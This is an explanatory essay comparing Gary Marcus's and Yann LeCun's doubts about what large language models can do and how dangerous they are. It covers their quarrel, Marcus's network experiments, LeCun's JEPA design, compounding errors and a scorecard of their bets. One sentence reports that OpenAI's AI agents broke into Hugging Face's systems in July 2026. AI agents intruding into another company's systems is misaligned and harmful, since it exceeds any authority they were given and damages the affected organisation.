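# Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun: doubting what AI can do versus doubting that it is dangerous

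## Who the two critics are and what they quarrel about

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are two of the most prominent critics of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and many other AI products. Both are professors at New York University (NYU), Marcus now emeritus, and both think these models alone will not lead to machines with human-like intelligence, but they give governments nearly opposite advice. Marcus considers present AI dangerous and wants strict public oversight of the companies that make it. LeCun thinks the fear that people will lose control of AI is unfounded, and he expects rules on research to do harm. They were once friendly and have quarreled in public since 2018.

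### Two careers

LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, is a computer scientist. According to Fortune (2025), he earned a diploma in electrical engineering at ESIEE Paris in 1983 and a doctorate at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987. He studied neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. His dissertation proposed an early form of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the network's error. He later developed convolutional networks, which could read handwritten digits and whose later versions became the standard method for image recognition after 2012. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks.

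LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where he became chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he was leaving to start a company, as Olson reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (2025). He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and still holds a chair at NYU, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Brown University (2026) reported in April that AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion.

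Marcus came to AI from psychology, where he studied how children learn. Hoffmann notes in *'Not on the Best Path'* that Marcus was writing about neural networks as early as 1992, in a monograph on language acquisition. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued for what people now call neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs. Joyner (2017) reports in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* that Uber bought his startup, Geometric Intelligence, and that he launched Uber's AI laboratory. Project Syndicate's *Gary Marcus* lists him as the founder of a second company, Robust.AI. The wider public knows him from his newsletter and his books, including *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in LeCun's own department, and more recently *Taming Silicon Valley*.

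An older dispute lies behind theirs. As a student, LeCun read a book about a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that humans have an inborn capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that people learn most of it. A *Financial Times* interview from January 2026, quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, describes reading it as the moment that set his course. LeCun favored learning. Marcus, a nativist, thinks that minds start out with a great deal of built-in structure and that machines will need it too.

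### What a language model is, and two ways of doubting

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The training software splits a huge collection of writing into words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" might get a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. The software then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. To write, the finished model picks a next piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

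Developers then train the model further. According to LeCun and Manyika, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts its parameters to favor the answers they liked; if the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it. Developers can also connect a model to software tools and let it act over many steps with little human direction, which makes it an AI agent.

Both critics accept that this works well for language, but they question what else it can do. Marcus told Hoffmann that the models approximate the way humans use language and are "extremely good at that". LeCun, who had spent a decade trying to make prediction work for video, was surprised by how well such a simple method worked for text.

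That doubt is *capability skepticism*, the doubt that present AI systems, or the methods behind them, can do what their makers say or expect. *Risk skepticism* is doubt that AI will cause a stated kind of serious harm. A person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks a car's brakes don't work as advertised has reason to fear the car more, and someone who thinks a machine is very capable may still see no reason why it would hurt anybody. The second definition says "stated" because a person can doubt one kind of harm and fear another.

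Crossing the two questions gives four positions:

| | Fears serious harm from AI | Dismisses serious harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts its capabilities** | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |
| **Accepts its capabilities** | Geoffrey Hinton | Optimists who expect powerful machines and little danger |

Hinton's place in the table shows how much LeCun disagrees with his closest colleagues. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that, of the three men who shared the Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply worried about AI. The table's entries for Marcus and LeCun are provisional and will be corrected below.

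### From a shared stage to open quarrel

On October 5, 2017, Marcus and LeCun debated at an event of the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* The philosopher David Chalmers chaired it. The organizers presented the debate as the old argument between nature and nurture in a new setting. According to them, LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most in building advanced AI, while Marcus held that such systems would stay limited unless engineers built in much more knowledge of particular domains.

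The debate was civil. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he had sent LeCun a list of points on which they agreed, that LeCun confirmed it the same day, and that he opened the debate with it. The core of their agreement is easy to reconstruct from what each was saying at the time. LeCun has said that since about 2015 he had been telling audiences that supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, were not enough to match the learning of animals and people. Three months after the debate, Marcus argued in print that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, needed to be combined with other techniques. Both thought the methods of 2017 were insufficient, and they disagreed about what to add.

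Marcus now remembers the disagreement as sharper than the organizers made it. In his 2024 *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, he describes LeCun as arguing that machines need no innate structure at all. That would be an odd view for LeCun to hold, because his best-known work, the convolutional network, has structure built in before any learning starts. The designer makes the network apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so that it treats a shape the same way wherever the shape appears. Marcus has pointed out this irony.

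The friendship ended that winter. On January 2, 2018, Marcus posted a long paper, "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", and LeCun dismissed it on Twitter as "mostly wrong". Marcus complains that LeCun never said which parts were wrong, and that LeCun misread the paper as a call to abandon deep learning, when it recommended keeping deep learning as one tool among several. LeCun had once posted a photograph of the two of them and called Marcus his favorite critic. After LeCun's Turing Award was announced in 2019, the picture circulated again, but someone had cropped Marcus out. Marcus is the only source for this story, which is evidence of how he felt about the award more than of anything LeCun did.

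Later in 2019 Marcus turned to language models. He wrote that GPT-2, an early model from the company OpenAI, had no stable grasp of how events unfold, and LeCun replied that Marcus was fighting "a rear-guard battle". In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. The title became a catchphrase, and LeCun repeatedly made fun of it. The essay criticized scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Marcus argued that the measures that rose with size did not capture comprehension, and that the so-called scaling laws were only observed regularities. They might stop holding, he wrote, as Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips, arguably had.

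### Who said it first

Within months LeCun was making his own criticisms. In June 2022 he posted a position paper on a different route to machine intelligence, and in September he explained it in a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He compared the field's approach to building a ladder to reach the moon. Scaling was necessary, he said, but not sufficient. Large language models might form part of a future intelligent system, but they lacked essential pieces.

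Marcus answered the next day in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022). He set LeCun's sentences beside older ones of his own, most of them from the paper that LeCun had called mostly wrong. In the most striking pair, both men used the image of a ladder. Marcus had written in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn’t necessarily get you to the moon."

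LeCun had also said in the interview that Marcus was a psychologist who had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. The claim about papers was false, and ZDNET added a list of five articles that Marcus supplied.

LeCun has been fairly consistent about credit. He told ZDNET that he claimed no priority for most of his paper, and he traced its treatment of planning to control theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Answering the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also claimed credit, he distinguished having an idea from making it work, first on a toy problem, then on a real one, then with a theory that explains it. He once told Marcus more bluntly on Twitter that to get credit for a solution, one has to propose a solution. He did not think Marcus had one. Of adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks, LeCun said, "I don't know how to do this." In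 2024, when Marcus suggested on LinkedIn that LeCun had come round to his ideas, LeCun asked which idea he meant, and Marcus replied with the open letter.

Marcus has a strong case that he made the negative claims first. Years before LeCun's interview, he said in print that deep learning would need supplementing and that language models lacked a model of the world, and LeCun was hostile when he said it. But priority does not show borrowing, and in 2022 Marcus did not allege any. He thought LeCun had probably reached the same conclusions honestly, by watching the methods fail. By November 2025 the charge had grown. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus called the pattern "plagiarism of ideas" and quoted an official American definition of the offense as appropriating someone else's idea without credit. That charge is hard to reconcile with independent discovery. Failing to cite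 earlier work is a real fault in a scholar, but a smaller one than plagiarism.

The 2025 essay also has a problem with timing. In it Marcus says that LeCun became a sharp public critic of language models only after ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, eclipsed Meta's own efforts. Two weeks before the release, LeCun was indeed praising Galactica, a Meta language model that the company withdrew after three days. But the ZDNET interview came out in September, and Marcus attacked it at the time because it contained his own criticisms. LeCun's tone did harden after ChatGPT, but the substance of his criticism predates it.

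In the essay, Marcus extends the complaint to convolutional networks. He credits their design to Kunihiko Fukushima, who published it in 1979 and 1980, and the first use of backpropagation in them to Wei Zhang and colleagues in 1988, a year before LeCun. This part of the quarrel is about LeCun's standing in general and has little to do with what language models can do.

Throughout the quarrel, Marcus kept saying how much he and LeCun had in common. When ZDNET interviewed him in turn, in *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), he said they agreed about scaling, reinforcement learning, language models, common sense and the need for models of how the world works. "In a different world, LeCun and I would be allies," he said. They still disagreed about symbols and innate structure, as they had in 2017. In January 2026, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus took LeCun's side over the break with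 Meta but predicted that LeCun's new company would probably fail for lack of symbols.

### The turn to regulation

Marcus linked bad engineering to social harm before ChatGPT was released. In a November 2021 interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he said that AI's technical inadequacies were already causing social problems, and that he was unsure whether its net contribution had been positive. ChatGPT brought this worry to a mass audience. In March 2023 he publicly debated whether the product would do more harm than good. He testified to the US Senate that spring, and from then on his argument with LeCun was also about law.

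Marcus's November 2023 post *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* shows the new alignment. The European Union was deciding what its AI law would require of generative AI, and several well-known researchers were arguing about it online. Marcus somewhat reluctantly sided with LeCun over Hinton on whether deep learning systems understand anything. On regulation and risk, he called LeCun "the one without a plausible argument" and declared the physicist Max Tegmark the winner, although he and Davis had just rejected Tegmark's claim that language models contain models of the world.

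Their disagreement has not narrowed. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and by the autumn reporters were asking both men about the incident and about AI safety in general. On September 29 PBS News published *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Two days later Forlini quoted LeCun as saying he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and was not worried "at all" that AI might wipe out humanity. On October 5 Marcus warned that AI would cost lives, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

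Marcus and LeCun make much the same complaint about AI, yet they give governments opposite advice about it. If doubts about what AI can do determined how much to fear it, at least one of them would have to be making a mistake in reasoning.

LeCun is skeptical of what today's AI methods can do, but he told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His calm about AI therefore can't depend on machines remaining less intelligent than people. He does see some risks, chiefly that AI will end up "controlled by a handful of companies", as he put it in a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*.

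Marcus is mostly afraid of what people do to one another with existing AI systems. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking, and grants that the damage to employment has so far been smaller than some people expected.

Marcus and LeCun both worry about the power of large companies. In his 2023 post, Marcus used that worry to argue for regulation, asking readers to tell European officials that they did not want big tech to run the world. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun used it to argue against restriction, warning that keeping AI under lock and key for safety would leave a few companies in control of everyone's "information diet".

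## What each says language models cannot do

Marcus's objection to large language models goes back to experiments he ran in 1997 on very small neural networks. He thinks the weakness he found also explains why chatbots make things up. LeCun's objection grew out of his efforts to make machines learn from video. He thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a program that only picks one piece of text after another can't plan. Both men conclude that language models lack an adequate *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and what follows from an action.

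### The network that saw only even numbers

Suppose the binary number 0010 goes with 0010, 1000 with 1000, 1010 with 1010, and 0100 with 0100. What goes with 1111? Nearly everyone says 1111, because the rule seems to be "copy the input", or f(x) = x, which mathematicians call the identity function. But all four examples are even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so they fit another rule just as well: copy the first three digits and write 0 at the end. That rule gives 1110.

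Marcus gave this task to networks with one input node for each binary digit, one output node for each digit, and a layer of hidden nodes in between. He trained them by backpropagation, on even numbers only, and then tried them on numbers they had not met. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives typical results:

| Input | In the training examples? | Typical human answer | Typical network output |
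|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 (ten) | Yes | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 (six) | No, but even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (three) | No, and odd | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 (fifteen) | No, and odd | 1111 | 1110 |

The networks handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one. Marcus (2018) writes in *Deep Learning* that, for these networks, f(15) = 14. Adding hidden nodes or layers did not help.

The cause lies in the arithmetic of backpropagation, which Marcus works through in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. After each example, the procedure changes the strength, or weight, of every connection according to a product:

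change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving node × activity of the sending node

If the last digit is always 0, the activity of its input node is always 0. The product is then 0 too, so the connections leading out of that node never change. The weights leading into an output node depend on that node's own errors and not on its neighbors', so the last output node learns only that its correct value is 0. The network may have learned to copy digits in the other three columns, but this learning does not transfer to the fourth. Marcus found that it did not transfer even though the columns share the hidden nodes.

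Marcus tested whether the network failed only because it had never seen a 1 in the last place. He trained a network both to copy a number and to invert it (turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1), with an extra input node to signal which job to do. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111, even though its training had included many examples with a final 1.

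Marcus grants that the network makes no mathematical mistake, since none of its examples ends in 1 and it extends that pattern. People extend a different pattern from the same examples, and he sees evidence of this kind of generalization even in infants. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and his colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as ABA (*ga na ga*). They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern and some in another, such as *wo fe fe*. The infants looked longer toward the source of the sound when the pattern was new, even though the syllables were new in both cases.

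Marcus concluded from this that such networks *interpolate* well, handling cases that lie among their training examples, but *extrapolate* badly to cases outside them. He has used this distinction ever since. Researchers now call the ability to extrapolate in this way out-of-distribution generalization.

### From odd numbers to invented facts

The rule f(x) = x contains a variable, x, which can stand for any number. To use the rule, a system must *bind* the variable to a particular value, such as 1111. Computers do this all the time, whether or not the value has come up before. Marcus thinks minds do something similar. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, he splits that view into three claims that could be true or false separately: minds represent relationships between variables; they build larger structures out of smaller ones, so that the book on the table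 differs from the table on the book; and they distinguish individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general.

Marcus connects his claim about individuals to hallucination, the false statements that models present as fact. In 2019 he tested GPT-2 with short stories. In one, six frogs sat on a log, then two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. In another, someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". Each answer was of the right kind, a number or a place, but was incorrect. A simple program that stored the number of frogs on the log and updated it would have answered seven.

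Marcus explains chatbots' invented biographies the same way. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, he describes an AI-written profile of the American actor Harry Shearer, who played the bassist in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. The profile called Shearer British and got the character's name wrong. Marcus thinks that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", and that the model followed this association because it had no record of Shearer's nationality. His explanation fits the nationality error well, but he inferred it from the output and reports no experiment that would distinguish it from other explanations.

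In 2001 Marcus limited his critique to multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks of his experiments, and said he could not rule out designs that nobody had yet proposed. Later designs avoid the exact problem he found. A convolutional network reuses its filter, so what it learns in one part of an image holds in every other, as Marcus acknowledges. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, likewise uses the same weights at every position in a text. The backpropagation arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that language models must fail as the small networks did, so the case that they do has to rest on how they behave.

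Marcus thinks language models repeat an old pattern on a larger scale, doing well near their training data and breaking down far from it. He told Hoffmann that six researchers at Apple had recently found this pattern again. He explained it with a distinction from philosophy. The *extension* of "even number" is the list of all even numbers, and its *intension* is what the term means. He said networks work from the list and never get the meaning.

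The best-known reply to Marcus is *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, which points out that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in the GPT models were soon fixed in later versions. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he attributed this to larger samples of human language and saw no sign that the models had gained a model of the world.

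That answer may be correct, but it makes his theory harder to test. If he counts a question as close to the training data whenever the model succeeds and far from it whenever the model fails, no result can count against him. He needs a measure of distance that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. He had one in 1997, because he chose the training examples himself and knew that they included no odd numbers. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial language models knows the training data in such detail.

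### Joining networks to symbols

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems. Marcus (2025) argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that networks learn well but generalize weakly, and that symbolic systems do the reverse. A programmer can write y = x + 2 without showing the computer any examples, and the line works for numbers that no one has ever entered. But the programmer had to write the line, and Marcus admits that symbols alone explain nothing about learning.

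In a hybrid, a neural network and an ordinary program would divide the work. For the frogs, the network could turn the story into instructions (set the count to 6, subtract 2, add 3) and the program could carry them out. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a similar division in the early 1990s to explain how children learn the English past tense. In their account, a rule adds *-ed* to any verb, even a newly invented one, while something like a neural network stores the irregular forms. Marcus cites DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as a working hybrid. Its networks estimate how promising a position is, while a conventional search program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and the networks play worse without that search.

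In 2020, Marcus proposed that a machine should have, besides search, a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, a way to reason over that knowledge, and a running model of the particular people and objects in a situation. For example, it should know that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. This holds for any bottle and any drink, and people easily extend it to a bottle full of ball bearings. Given a prompt about a broken glass bottle of water, GPT-2 continued that the water would "probably roll".

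LeCun's concern with this is how to train it. Backpropagation requires each step to respond smoothly to slight changes in the parameters. The result of a symbolic rule such as "if x is greater than y, do A, otherwise do B" stays the same and then flips, so most small changes give training no slope to follow. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) names this conflict between learning by gradients and reasoning by logic as one of the three main problems AI research has to solve.

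Marcus counts many kinds of system as neurosymbolic. He has applied the label to AlphaGo and Google Search, and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he applies it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the field a "broad church". Under so wide a definition, almost any language model connected to ordinary software qualifies. The thesis still contradicts the view that scaling alone is enough, but it is a much weaker criticism of companies that already give their models calculators, databases and programs to run.

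### What text leaves out

LeCun begins with how little practice people need. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, which the teenager knows before ever driving. LeCun attributes this difference to the world models that people and animals have, acquired mostly by watching. Infants learn in their first months that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and later that unsupported things fall. On this view, common sense is the ability to use such models to fill in blanks and to tell what is likely from what is impossible.

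LeCun argues that much common-sense knowledge appears in no text because nobody needs to write it down. In his view, a language model has no contact with the reality that words describe, so any common sense it has is shallow. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that a large model's training text came to roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes. He compared this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around fifty times as much as the model's training text.

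Bytes are a crude measure of knowledge, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next, while text is already condensed. Years earlier, in a 2020 footnote, Marcus had doubted that training GPT-2 on images as well as words would fix its problems, and noted that blind children develop rich models of the world without any visual input. This is strong evidence against the idea that the amount of visual data is decisive, but weaker evidence against LeCun's broader point, since blind children still touch things, drop them and bump into them.

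LeCun's second complaint is more technical. A language model can give every token (a word or part of a word) a probability because its vocabulary is a finite list. A list of all possible video frames would be too long to use. Even for a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Predicting every pixel is also pointless, because no one can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun concludes that a machine should predict only what is both predictable and important about the future.

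### How JEPA would learn and plan

The design he proposes for this is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take a short video of a car approaching a fork in the road, x, and the video of what happens next, y. A network called an encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s(x), and another encoder turns y into s(y). Ideally the lists record where the car is and how it is moving, and leave out the trees. A third network, the predictor, then estimates s(y) from s(x). Nothing in the first video shows which way the car will turn, so the predictor gets a small extra input, z, that can stand for "left" or "right". The error, which LeCun calls energy, is the distance D between the prediction and the actual representation:

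E(x, y, z) = D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z))

For each pair of videos, the training procedure finds the z with the lowest energy and adjusts the networks to lower the energy further. Suppose the representation is a single number, −1 for the left road and +1 for the right, and the predictor outputs −1 when z is 0 and +1 when z is 1. If the car ends up at 0.9, the squared distances from these outputs are 3.61 and 0.01, so the procedure picks z = 1 and has little to correct. If cars turned each way equally often, a predictor without z would minimize its average error by outputting 0, which would put the car on the barrier between the two roads.

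The prediction error would be zero if both encoders output the same list of numbers whatever the videos show, but those numbers would be useless. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training must also push the encoders to keep as much information about their videos as they can. One method, VICReg, makes the numbers vary from one video to another and keeps them uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat the same information. Training must also limit how much information z can carry. Otherwise, z could contain the whole answer, and the predictor could copy it and ignore x.

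All this teaches a machine to predict. To act, LeCun would put the predictor inside a larger system and have it forecast the effects of possible actions. One round of planning goes like this:

1. The perception module estimates the present state of the world, s[0].
2. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model computes where they would lead, one step at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
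4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the system adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to bring the total cost down, and the system repeats steps 2 to 5 until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The system carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again, and starts over.

The cost module has a trainable part, which estimates future costs, and a fixed part, which engineers wire in and the machine cannot alter. The fixed part is the main reason LeCun is confident that people can make future machines safe.

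Working through the steps of a plan is slow, so LeCun would also use finished plans to train a faster network that goes straight from a situation to an action. Similarly, a learner driver has to think about every gear change at first, but with enough practice changes gear without thinking.

In 2022 most of this was a research plan, which LeCun wrote would probably take many years. He did not know whether a layered version of JEPA could learn a hierarchy of concepts from video. The configurator is the module meant to break a complex task into smaller goals. LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the design and left open how it would do this.

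### Do errors pile up?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models came after the 2022 paper, in his talks. Suppose each token a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and that these chances are independent. Then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer about 0.7%. A smaller e only slows the decline. LeCun concludes that generating text token by token is the wrong method for long chains of reasoning.

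The formula is mathematically correct, but its result depends mostly on its assumptions. One is that errors are independent, which LeCun himself told Fridman was a strong assumption. If instead a model makes no errors on half of its questions and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half, the average is still 1% per token. But at 500 tokens the model gets about half of all answers right, instead of 0.7%, because the errors are concentrated in the questions it handles badly.

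The formula also treats every wrong turn as final. A person doing a long calculation makes slips, sees that a total looks odd, and goes back. If a model catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the chance of a lasting one falls from 1% to 0.05% per token:

| Length of answer | No errors repaired | 95% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 95% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 78% |
| 5,000 tokens | effectively 0% | 8% |

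*Reasoning models*, on the market since 2024, are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. The working often contains a false step followed by a correction. These models generally do better on mathematics and programming problems than models that reply at once, although they write many times more tokens. If e were fixed and errors could not be corrected, the extra length should have made them worse. They still produce one token at a time, so token-by-token writing can't be the fatal flaw that the formula implies.

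The last row of the table shows where LeCun's argument still applies. Over 5,000 tokens, even a 95% repair rate is far too low, and the model would need to fix about 99.5% of its errors to get back to 78%. The model can also repair only the errors that it or another program detects. A computer can run code and report that it fails, but no similar test catches a wrong nationality in a biography. So the formula is best read as a warning about long tasks whose errors nobody can check, and how often models fail at those tasks has to be measured.

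JEPA would face the same problem. Its world model predicts each state from the one it has just predicted, so a small mistake early in a plan can grow into a large one later. To limit these errors, LeCun would have the system act briefly, observe the world again and replan. An AI agent built on a language model can do something similar when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

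### The same gap, filled differently

On the diagnosis the two men are close. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Marcus reposted a series of LeCun's remarks on language models and wrote that he would "not disagree with a single word". When he later explained hallucination, he said that the models lacked what "people like Yann LeCun or Judea Pearl or I" would call a world model. (Pearl is a computer scientist known for work on causation.)

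But they have different things in mind. Marcus imagines something like the inner workings of a video game, which keeps a record of each character's location, health and possessions and updates it as things happen. A programmer could open the record and read where the dry cleaning is. LeCun imagines lists of numbers that a network has learned because they help it predict. Nobody specifies in advance what each number stands for, and there may be no single entry for the dry cleaning.

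Marcus rejected LeCun's route years before the JEPA paper. LeCun had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus called this useful, but wrote that such systems would still need enormous amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables. If the even-number problem comes from the absence of variables, training on more video won't fix it. LeCun cites Marcus and Davis as proponents of the view that networks need hard-wired circuits for handling symbols. He thinks most reasoning amounts to searching for actions that minimize a cost function, and that learned representations can support the search. He leaves open whether this covers every kind of human reasoning.

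Marcus and LeCun disagree less on this point than they appear to. LeCun accepts that some choices, such as turning left or right at a fork, are all-or-nothing, and that a machine may have to search a tree of options to make them, as AlphaGo does. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid of neural networks and symbols, so LeCun's fallback is neurosymbolic by his definition.

Both would also build some things in before learning starts. LeCun fixes the modules and the basic drives, and expects the machine to learn what an object is. Marcus suspects that variables, the distinction between individuals and kinds, and perhaps basic notions of space, time and objects must be there from the start. LeCun cites the ages at which infants acquire one concept after another as a sign that they learn them by observation. Marcus cites seven-month-olds who pick up an abstract pattern in two minutes, and later work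 that found similar abilities in newborns, as a sign that some of the machinery is there before learning. Neither kind of evidence shows what a machine would need, since engineers don't have to copy infants.

A network that learned from video alone to keep track of objects, and then applied a rule to cases unlike any it had seen, would support LeCun over Marcus. If such networks kept failing until engineers added explicit variables, that would support Marcus instead. Both would be wrong about language models if a language model trained mainly on text, with no separate symbolic component, learned to do these things reliably.

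## How their doubts have fared since 2022

Marcus and LeCun both have mixed records. Marcus was right about several deadlines that others missed, and current tests support what both men say about unreliable answers. But language models have learned something that LeCun said they never would, and in November 2026 a language model helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

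Critics of AI and their opponents often confuse three kinds of claim. "GPT-2 can't count frogs on a log" is about one existing model. A test can settle it in an afternoon, but the model's failure would prove only this claim. "Larger models still won't be able to count frogs" is a forecast about scaling, which can't be tested until the larger models exist. "Language models are a dead end" is about a whole approach, and someone can go on believing it after the forecast about frogs turns out wrong, because there is always something else the models can't do yet.

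### The scorecard

| Who and when | Claim | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2022 | Tesla will not ship a car that can drive itself anywhere in 2022 or 2023 | Tesla shipped none | Right |
| Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI will manage at most two of five named tasks | Two look close or met | Open |
| Marcus, 2024 | No AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | None was | Right |
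| Marcus, 2024 | Methods that rely on checkable answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Mathematics has advanced very fast, and so has software | Right so far |
| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027 | Several look close, but the hardest three do not | Open, leaning his way |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 | Wrong |
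| LeCun, 2024 | AI can pass the bar exam but can't learn to load a dishwasher as a child does | He still says robots need a new kind of AI | Fair in 2024, but no deadline |
| LeCun, May 2024 | Nobody has even a hint of a design for AI smarter than a house cat | No agreed test exists | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, no sensible person will build AI systems around language models | The strongest public systems are still built around them | Open |

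### Marcus's bets

Marcus bets against people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected it by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He offered Musk $100,000 on five tasks that he thought AI would still fail in 2029:

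- follow a film;
- answer questions about a novel;
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the tasks. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and others added money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published the challenge in *Fortune* with the stake at $500,000. A week after the first offer, Musk had not replied. In June 2024 Marcus added a condition, which he called a clarification, that a single system had to do all three tasks. The condition fits the word "general", but it also makes Marcus less likely to lose the bet.

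In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus recounts that he offered to bet against that too, and that an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast as missed. The site had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and four had failed. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

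Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a harder version of the bet on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage dropped the kitchen, because they did not want progress in robotics to decide the result. They kept the other four tasks and added six:

- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- master almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
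- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write a Pulitzer-caliber book;
- write an Oscar-caliber screenplay;
- make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

The last three must involve little or no human help. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At those stakes, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the prize is the choice of charity.

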